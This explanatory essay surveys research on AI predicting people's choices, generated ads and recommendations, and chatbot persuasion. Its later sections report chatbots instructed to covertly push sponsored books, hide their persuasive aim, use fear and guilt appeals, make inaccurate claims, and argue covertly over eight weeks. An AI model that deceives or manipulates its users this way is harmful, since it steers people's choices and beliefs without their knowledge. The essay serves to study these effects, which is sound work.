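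A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them herself. Suppose someone would answer yes to a question on nine occasions out of ten. She would give the same answer on two occasions 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts yes would be right 90 per cent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90/0.82 = 1.10. With GPT-4o, Park and colleagues' simulations scored slightly above 1 on a few factual questions, such as whether the person's mother had worked. But however much data the model had about this woman's past, it couldn't predict when she would answer no unless the data also recorded what makes her answer change.

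### Preferences that people construct when asked

Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling an existing one. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people considered two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to focus more on the odds when choosing and more on the size of the prize when pricing. If so, neither answer is the person's true preference, and a model needs information about how the question will be asked to predict the answer.

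People can answer inconsistently even when they have a preference, because they misread questions or press the wrong button. Jenke and King (2026) pose this problem in the title of a working paper, *Who's to blame for survey instability: Respondents with nonexistent preferences or researchers with flawed measures?* Better questions would reveal more stable preferences for a model to predict if flawed measures are to blame, but they won't help much if the preferences don't exist until someone asks.

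When a person constructs her preferences as she chooses, they are harder to predict from data about her past, but she may be easier to influence. A platform controls part of the situation in which she forms her preferences, because it decides which options appear together, in what order and with what description. This influence may not last beyond the immediate choice, since she may construct a different preference the next time.

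### Why predicting a choice differs from knowing what would change it

A model that can predict which album a man will play next Friday may have no idea what would make him play something else. For that it needs the difference between two outcomes, only one of which can happen:

$$\tau_i = y_i(\text{message}) - y_i(\text{no message})$$

Here $y_i$ is what person $i$ would think or do in each case, and $\tau_i$ is the effect of the message on that person. Suppose the true effect is 2 points on a 100-point scale and the model's prediction of each outcome is typically 10 points off. If the two errors are unrelated, the predicted difference is typically about 14 points off, seven times the true effect. If the model makes the same error in both cases, the errors cancel, and even a poor predictor can get the effect right. A model's accuracy at predicting choices is therefore a bad guide to its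 accuracy at predicting effects. Researchers can't check $\tau_i$ directly, so they compare averages across groups.

LLMs are good at predicting how people respond on average in experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar et al.) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. More capable models clearly predict better. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber et al., 2024) tested models' forecasts of the results of a single large experiment. GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.07 and GPT-4's at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts.

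This would help someone choose the most persuasive of a hundred drafts without testing them all on people. Choosing the best message for each person is harder, because the model would have to know how a message's effect depends on who receives it. Researchers call an effect that depends on a second factor an interaction. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 per cent of the interactions. Many of those interactions were probably between two features of an experiment rather than between a message and a kind of person, so this is only indirect evidence about tailoring messages to individuals.

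The models are also poor at predicting how large an effect will be. Park and colleagues ran five experiments on both the participants and their simulations. Simulations based on the interviews overstated the effects by a median factor of 3.3 with GPT-4o and 5.2 with Opus 5.5, although the newer model ranked the effects better. An operator could correct for a constant exaggeration, but with GPT-4o it ranged from about 1.3 times in an experiment on blame to 9 times in one on power and trust. Someone who used such a simulation to plan a 5-point shift in opinion might get nearly 4 points or just over half a point.

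## What does a system gain by generating content instead of selecting it?

If a viewer would most enjoy a twenty-minute film without narration about lighthouse keepers, a recommender can only offer the closest match in its catalogue, perhaps an hour-long series about the sea. A system that generates video could make the film. If she stopped watching after four minutes, it could make another with a quicker opening.

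*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) calls this personalised content generation. Ordinary AI image and text tools work from the prompt someone types, but this kind of system also uses what it knows about the user's preferences. Generating content should help most where the catalogue has little that the user would like. Someone who likes funny dog videos already has more of them than she could watch in a lifetime, so a new one adds little unless it is better than the best of those.

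### A hundred times as many candidates

Suppose a system has $n$ candidates whose true appeal to a viewer follows a bell curve, and it shows her the one with the highest predicted appeal. If $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and true appeal, the item she gets will on average beat a typical candidate by

$$\text{gain} = \rho \times \mathbb{E}\left[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_n)\right]$$

standard deviations, where each $Z$ is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. The second factor is how far the top score stands above the average score. Only a fraction $\rho$ of that lead is real, because the top candidate usually owes part of its score to a lucky prediction error.

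| Candidates | Gain with a correlation of 0.3 | Gain with a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 SD | 0.92 SD |
| 100 | 0.75 SD | 1.50 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.97 SD | 1.94 SD |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 SD | 2.92 SD |

If the correlation between predicted and actual responses falls from 0.6 to 0.3, a system has to choose from 1,000 candidates instead of 10 to get about the same result. Large recommenders already choose from millions of items, and going from one million to ten million would add only about 9 per cent to the gain from selection.

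The formula assumes that the candidates are independent. Drafts from one LLM often resemble each other, so a thousand of them may improve the pick no more than a few dozen independent ones would. But a generative system can also improve its average draft, which ranking can't do. If it learns to write drafts that are 0.5 SD better on average, its pick also improves by 0.5 SD, however poor its predictions are. To learn this, it needs to know which drafts people like.

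### Training an LLM on advertising clicks

Meta has tried to teach an LLM this with advertising text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) started from old Facebook ads that advertisers had run in several versions that differed only in wording. They trained a reward model on the click rates of about seven million pairs of versions, then used it to train an LLM, AdLlama, much as developers train chatbots on human approval.

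On pairs outside its training data, the reward model picked the better version only about 57 per cent of the time. If scores and click rates follow bell curves, that implies a correlation of about 0.22 between them. The scores' correlation with true appeal is probably higher, because the click rates were noisy. For example, an ad with 2,000 views, the minimum in the data, and a click rate of 3 per cent gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8 by chance.

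Training against such a weak reward model has limits. AdLlama's scores kept rising as training went on, but after a certain point its text became repetitive or irrelevant, and the reward model wrongly rated it highly. The researchers therefore chose an earlier version of AdLlama, using a second reward model and some human ratings.

They then ran a randomised trial with 34,849 American advertisers for ten weeks in early 2024. Half could get suggestions from AdLlama, and half from an LLM that Meta had trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 per cent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 clicks per 100 views, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their ads, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, so some of the gain may have come from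 selection.

Both groups had an AI writing tool, so the trial measured the value of training on clicks rather than the value of AI text. AdLlama suggested versions to the advertiser rather than writing for individuals. The advertiser chose up to five, and Meta's system decided which to show. All the researchers were current or former Meta employees.

Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Clicks are an even weaker measure of tastes than of purchases. If better wording gets more people to click on a bookshop's ad, some of them may have wanted a book already, and others may leave the shop's website after three seconds.

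### How little one viewer's clicks reveal

A system that revises an item for one person has even less data to learn from. An experiment needs about 122,000 views of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between click rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent, and nobody sees an ad that often. Larger differences take fewer views to detect, but if a viewer finishes 20 per cent of videos of one kind and 40 per cent of another, the system still needs about 80 viewings of each kind to be fairly sure of the difference.

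Companies get around this by generating content for groups of people instead of individuals. *HLLM-Creator* (2025) describes a system that writes titles for search ads on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. According to the paper, LLMs are too slow to write a title during each search, so the system sorts users into 256 groups and an LLM writes titles in advance for the groups most likely to respond to each ad. Thousands of people therefore share each personalized title. When someone searches, the system picks from the stored titles, so it is still a recommender, with an LLM supplying part of the catalogue.

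A grocery platform has tried something similar with the headings it displays products under. In *A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations* (2026), an LLM wrote themes and search keywords to suit shoppers, and the system filled each theme with existing products. In a randomised test, shoppers added 2.7 per cent more items to their carts per page view, but only 1.0 per cent more per visit. The platform stored and reused the generated text to save money.

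A viewer who can say why she disliked a video gives the system far more information. But her explanation describes what she wants now, so it mainly helps the system serve her existing taste.

### Do people discount what AI has made?

Experiments comparing AI-made and human-made ads have had mixed results. According to an abstract published by Compass Lexecon (2025), an economics consultancy, images made entirely by AI got up to 19 per cent more clicks in the field than ads by human experts, while human designs modified by AI did no better than the originals. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) also reports that AI images outperformed human designs, as well as images from a model optimised only for beauty. But *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) found no overall effect on click rates when people made ads with AI, even though the text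 was better. BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* describes a comparison of ads from the same advertiser, campaign and day, in which AI-made and human-made ads did equally well.

Part of the explanation may be whether people can tell that an image is AI-generated. *AI in disguise* analysed more than 16 billion displays of ads from over 7,000 advertisers. AI images got more clicks than human-made ones only if they didn't look like AI. According to a summary by the Technical University of Munich, people thought that roughly 59 per cent of the AI ads might be human work. Vivid colours made AI images look artificial, while prominent faces made them look human-made. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so the images that looked human-made may also have been better in other ways.

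Tests of labelling give more direct evidence. In the study Compass Lexecon summarises, ads labelled as AI-made got 31.5 per cent fewer clicks than unlabelled human ads, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If the same images without a label would have got 19 per cent more clicks than the human ads, the label reduced their clicks by about 42 per cent. People also rated identical images lower when they knew AI had made them.

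Not everyone discounts an ad because AI made it. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), 29.4 per cent of participants chose an AI ad despite knowing its origin. LLM ads tailored to the reader's personality did about as well as human-made ads, while LLM ads built on general principles of persuasion did better. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that the main strength of generated ads is that they can be tailored to the individual.

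### Feeds in which AI makes every video

OpenAI and Meta both launched feeds of AI-generated short videos in September 2025. OpenAI's Sora app let people generate videos from typed descriptions and share them. Downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to about 1.1 million by February, according to estimates in iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. The app earned an estimated $2.1 million from users in total. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app, and a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) states that the product has been unavailable since 26 April.

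OpenAI gave no reason when it announced Sora's closure. Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) attributes it to how much computing power the app used. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes growing criticism of deepfakes, including videos of dead celebrities. So the closure doesn't show that people dislike generated video, though the fall in downloads suggests that some of the early interest was curiosity.

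Meta's feed, Vibes, began inside its Meta AI app. In February 2026 Meta was testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*. Kumari (2026), in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*, noted that Meta spoke of "strong early traction" but gave no usage figures. Meta did say that people had generated three times as much content in the Meta AI app as a year earlier, but Social Media Today points out that Vibes didn't exist then.

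Neither feed was much of a test of content made for one viewer. As on TikTok, users came up with the videos and chose which to share, and the app showed them to other people, though the videos were generated by AI rather than filmed. A company would also have to pay to generate a new video for every viewer, whereas a recommender can show the same clip to ten million people at almost no extra cost.

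### Advertisements beside a chatbot's answers

Text costs far less to generate than video, and chatbots already write a new answer for each user. OpenAI began showing ads to some American ChatGPT users in February 2026. By November it had reported more than 100,000 advertisers and revenue equivalent to $1 billion a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*.

Ads in ChatGPT appear on labelled cards, separate from the answer. According to Search Engine Journal's *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads*, OpenAI chooses them through an auction that factors in relevance, based mainly on the topic of the conversation. So although ChatGPT generates the answer, the ad system selects from existing ads much as a recommender would.

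Few people click on ads in ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S* reports 0.73 clicks per 100 replies with an ad in the United States and 1.91 in Brazil, based on a panel of users. Those who do click seldom buy. A working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, reported in Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S*, found that 0.37 per cent of visits from ChatGPT ads led to a purchase, compared with 1.17 per cent of visits from paid search ads. ChatGPT ads brought in $0.89 per visit, and search ads brought in $2.45.

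One advertiser accounted for two-thirds of the ChatGPT ad purchases, so these averages depend heavily on that advertiser. People who search for a product may also be closer to buying it than people who are chatting. Still, access to the conversation hasn't yet given ChatGPT's ads an obvious advantage.

Before the ads arrived, about 2.2 per cent of visits from the unpaid links in ChatGPT's answers led to a purchase, roughly six times the rate for ad visits, though across a different set of websites. Kaiser and Schulze suggest that ads could become more valuable if OpenAI put them into the answers, but that more people might then distrust what ChatGPT tells them. OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from answers.

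### When the answer is the advertisement

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot promotes products in its answers. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the effects were similar across all five.

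| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Random choice would give 20 per cent. Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of generation, because the chatbot displayed sponsored books first in both and only its instructions about what to write differed. The persuasive writing added 34 percentage points. The difference between a search page and a neutral chatbot was small enough to be due to chance.

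"Sponsored" labels had no clear effect, whereas "AI-made" labels on ads did. Only 22 per cent of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias, and 15 per cent did when it had instructions to hide its aim.

This is a large effect on readers' choices, in a direction that someone else picked. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue for a reader, it got the five closest matches, one of them sponsored. It could therefore steer someone who asked for a thriller from one thriller to another, but the experiment didn't test whether it could make that person want romances instead.

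Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot really convinced people, because they were about as likely to keep their book rather than take a $1 bonus whether or not the chatbot had promoted it. But in every group more than 60 per cent took the dollar, although the average book cost $7.40. Most people seem to have cared little which book they got, which would make them easy to steer to another one. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were also no more likely to expect to read their book within a month. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups.

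The chatbots promoted sponsored books with warm, personal descriptions, but sales were more closely linked to how they described the other books. Conversations in which the chatbot added caveats about the alternatives, or described them briefly and flatly, were the most likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the link may not be causal. It is consistent with another study, however. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve LLMs instructed to favour sponsored products and found that a short request for a table could defeat those instructions. A table gives every product the same columns, which leaves less room to undersell the alternatives.

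## How far can conversation with an AI change minds, and does tailoring help?

Most people in the e-book experiment didn't much mind which book they got. People tend to have firmer views on issues like taxes and immigration, and the largest experiments on conversational AI have tried to change such views. A single conversation typically moves people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Giving the AI information about the person beforehand adds less than half a point.

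### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement, explained their view in writing, and then discussed the issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes. They then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

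The researchers varied several features of the chatbot, so they could estimate how much each one added.

| Change to the chatbot | Effect before the change (points) | Added by the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
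| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The benefit of conversation was similar with GPT-4o, at 2.9 points. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, but their study was much smaller. Seven replies usually contain more text than one short message, so the gain may come partly from people reading more.

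To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave the same conversational training to open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Among these, a model with ten times the computing power was 1.8 points more persuasive. Commercial models didn't follow this pattern reliably. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although both are probably larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is probably the same size, so OpenAI's later training must have made most of the difference.

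Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training models specifically to persuade. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations didn't clearly make them more persuasive. Using a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's view, worked better. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing between them to matter much.

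The combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers expected to work best shifted people's views by an average of 15.9 points overall, and by 26.5 points among those who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's side.

### More facts, and more of them wrong

The instruction to use facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight tested. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all versions of the chatbot.

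The researchers used an LLM with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The LLM rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the more persuasive versions of the chatbot were usually less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

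The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. In one test, when the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than when they asked it for real facts. Models may make false claims because they run out of good facts when trying to produce 25 in nine minutes.

### Debaters, canvassers and an AI that had to slow down

If a chatbot persuades by supplying a lot of information, it should have an advantage over people, who type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

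The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited ordinary online workers, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had entered a persuasion tournament.

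| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a non-political chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 12.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points in that experiment. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average.

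The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In another condition, the researchers therefore had the AI write about 55 words per reply and wait 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of zero and a plausible range of less than 2 points either way.

This is good evidence that the AI's lead didn't come mainly from understanding people better. The slower AI could still read and respond to everything people wrote, although its shorter replies gave it less room to respond. People's ratings also support this. When the AI slowed down, its scores for strong arguments and for how much people had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while its score for making them feel understood fell by about 7. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on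 stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who said they relied on facts.

The number of claims explains much of the AI's lead, but probably not all of it. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when it had to slow down. The 2025 experiments estimated 0.3 points per claim, so making 25 fewer claims should have led to a drop of 7.5 points. The actual drop was 4.2 points, so later claims probably add less than earlier ones.

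The debaters also seem to have been more persuasive per claim than the slower AI. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, but the slower AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and persuaded no better. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the slower AI in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI that made the same number of claims, though this difference could be due to chance. Good debaters may therefore persuade partly through something other than the number of claims they make.

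It isn't clear why more claims persuade more. Each one may add a little, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include an argument that suits the listener. If this is part of the reason, it would affect how much an AI could gain by tailoring.

### What the AI gains by knowing the person

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring the conversation. First, they gave the chatbot the person's initial rating and written explanation. Second, they trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine other facts about the person, such as age, party and political knowledge. Third, they gave the same information to the reward model that chose between draft replies. They found that untailored conversations moved people by 8.5 points. Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points (plausible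 range 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5 per cent, and none of the methods added more than 1 point.

Two of the eight instructions also told the chatbot to adapt to its listener, one by connecting the issue to the person's moral values and the other by drawing out the person's views at length before arguing. Both did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible.

However, these experiments measure only the value of knowing about someone in advance. A chatbot with no profile still adapts during the conversation. If a woman says she opposes a new tax because her shop is struggling, the chatbot can talk about small businesses in its next reply. To measure the full gain from tailoring, researchers could show people the chatbot's side of someone else's conversation and compare the effect with a live conversation. Conversation beat a 200-word message by 2.9 to 3.6 points, which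 gives a rough idea of how large that gain could be, but this difference also includes the effect of the additional text.

A simple model shows why a profile might add little to a long conversation. Suppose that each argument has a probability $p$ of being one that changes this person's mind, independently of the others, and that one such argument is enough. The chance that at least one of $n$ arguments succeeds is

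$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose also that a profile lets the chatbot choose arguments that are twice as likely to succeed, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2.

| Arguments in the conversation | Chance of success without a profile | Chance of success with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 12 | 72% | 93% |
| 37 | 98% | over 99.9% |

With one argument, the profile doubles the chance of success. With 37, it adds almost nothing, because the chatbot is likely to use a good argument anyway. The actual effect of more claims is smaller than in this model, but the model suggests that tailoring should help most when the AI can make only one point, as in an advertisement.

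The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Matching a video ad to one trait could help a good deal in experiments by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues. But Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring short written messages, although the model would predict a gain there too.

### Why earlier studies found larger gains

Some earlier studies found that tailoring helped more. Matz and colleagues found that AI messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a larger benefit in online debates when GPT-4 knew some of its opponent's traits.

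Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because researchers define and carry out personalisation differently. Matz and colleagues used people's psychology, while Hackenburg and colleagues used their politics, demographics and stated reasons. Personality may be more useful. But Simchon and colleagues found only that people rated ads matched to their personality as slightly more persuasive.

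If GPT-4 with a profile beats a human debater, the win doesn't show how much the profile helped, because GPT-4 might have won without it. Estimating how much the profile adds takes far more participants than showing that an AI can persuade at all.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Suppose people's final answers typically vary by 15 points after adjusting for their initial answers. With 400 people in each group, the measured gain from tailoring would have to be about 2 points to be statistically significant. That is nearly five times the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found. If the true gain were 0.43, a study of that size would usually miss it, and any gain it did detect would be far too high an estimate. Detecting a gain of 0.43 reliably would take about 19,000 people per group. The 2025 experiments were large enough to do this when their results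 were pooled, which is a good reason to give them more weight.

These studies don't show how much a far more detailed profile of a person could add. An assistant with a record of a year's conversations would know more about someone than nine facts and a short explanation. But even a good record of someone's opinions may not reveal which arguments would change those opinions.

### Votes, donations and investments

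Someone's view of a policy might be easier to change than their choice of candidate, which is more closely tied to party loyalty. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Scientific American, the US experiment involved more than 2,000 adults, who rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100.

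In all three countries, the conversations moved people towards the candidate they liked less, Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Lin and colleagues found larger effects than those of typical video ads, though political ads usually have very small effects. Akbulut and colleagues note that these chatbots, too, persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect didn't depend on hiding the AI's purpose.

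People give up more when they vote or donate than when they answer a survey. In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Earlier work had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act, so the researchers told the AI to focus on what a donation would achieve.

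Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. The AI's lead of about 15 pence is large for a £1 bonus, but the bonus was a small sum that people had only just received. The canvassers were also typing, and much of their usual skill may lie in talking to people face to face.

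Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal. The researchers instructed it either to avoid deception or to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt.

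The table covers people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the chatbot, and shows how many of them changed sides.

| Topic | Cards | Chatbot told not to deceive | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Anyone who crossed the midpoint of the scale, however slightly, counts as having changed sides, so the table doesn't show how far people moved. Some also acted on their new views. After talking to a chatbot, 60 to 62 per cent staked part of a small bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen, compared with 52 per cent after reading the cards. Donations to a political cause rose from 12 to about 15 per cent, but that could be chance.

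In the policy conversations, instructing the chatbot to manipulate people raised the share of its replies that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but had no clear effect on how many people changed their minds. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less successful than others. This doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, because the chatbot may have used them when it was already failing to persuade.

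The same model's results varied widely by topic, even with similar instructions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model repetitive about health, and that the health cards were unusually persuasive because they looked like customer reviews. Results also varied by country, and India differed from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

These differences make accurate steering harder. An operator who measured a chatbot's effect on British views of a tax could not assume the same effect in India, or on a health question. Even on one topic in one country, switching from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to the March 2025 version would have added 3.5 points to the effect. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot could move support to a chosen level.

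An average would also hide large differences between people. In the contest with human experts, 48 per cent of those who initially opposed the position the AI argued for ended up supporting it, while the rest did not. The comparable figure for the human groups was 24 to 34 per cent.

### What is left after a month, and after ten

In the first of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues questioned people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the shift remained. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month after conversations about candidates.

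In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 people whose conversations had taken place 5 to 10 months earlier. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), about 14 per cent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to tell apart from zero, so the AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. People who had talked to the AI about donating were no more likely than others to give generously when they received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

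The shifts seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40 per cent of the effect survived each month, only 1 per cent would remain after five months, far less than the 14 per cent researchers found. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues. A wish to please the researchers would not easily explain an effect that lasts for months, so at least some participants probably did change their minds.

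How much the fading matters depends on what the operator wants. A campaign needs a voter's new preference to last only until she votes, so it could arrange the conversation for the day before, if she agreed. An operator who wanted a change in people's values to last for years would have only about 2 points of the shift left ten months after a single conversation. They would probably have to repeat the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repetition would maintain the shift or add to it.

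## How much do AI assistants shift people in ordinary use?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In ordinary use, people may open ChatGPT for a recipe or a cover letter, and they can change the subject if politics comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a persuasive chatbot under conditions closer to ordinary use.

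### Eight weeks of covert argument

The preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's original view without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

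Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, enough to move that person to about the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. He doesn't doubt that AI can persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign ads in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. But the open conversation's 21-point effect would have been a poor forecast of the covert chatbot's effect, which was 1 point.

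### Rare arguments or weak ones?

The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If the policy came up for one participant in ten, and the covert argument moved those people as much as the open conversation did (0.36 SD), the average would be 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 SD, close to the observed effect. The average would be about the same if the policy came up for everyone but the argument hardly moved anyone.

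If the arguments were strong but rare, an operator could get a much larger effect by having the chatbot keep bringing up the policy, provided users put up with it. Bringing it up more often would help much less if the arguments were weak.

Either way, Kalla's conclusion holds for a subject that people seldom raise with a chatbot. It is less secure for subjects they raise often, such as their health or what to buy, and the experiment covered only one economic policy. Eight weeks is also a short time when someone might use an assistant for years.

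The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade, but this can't explain most of the gap. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, roughly 40 per cent of a shift remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect had faded that much, it would still have been about 0.14 SD, four times the effect of the covert chatbot.

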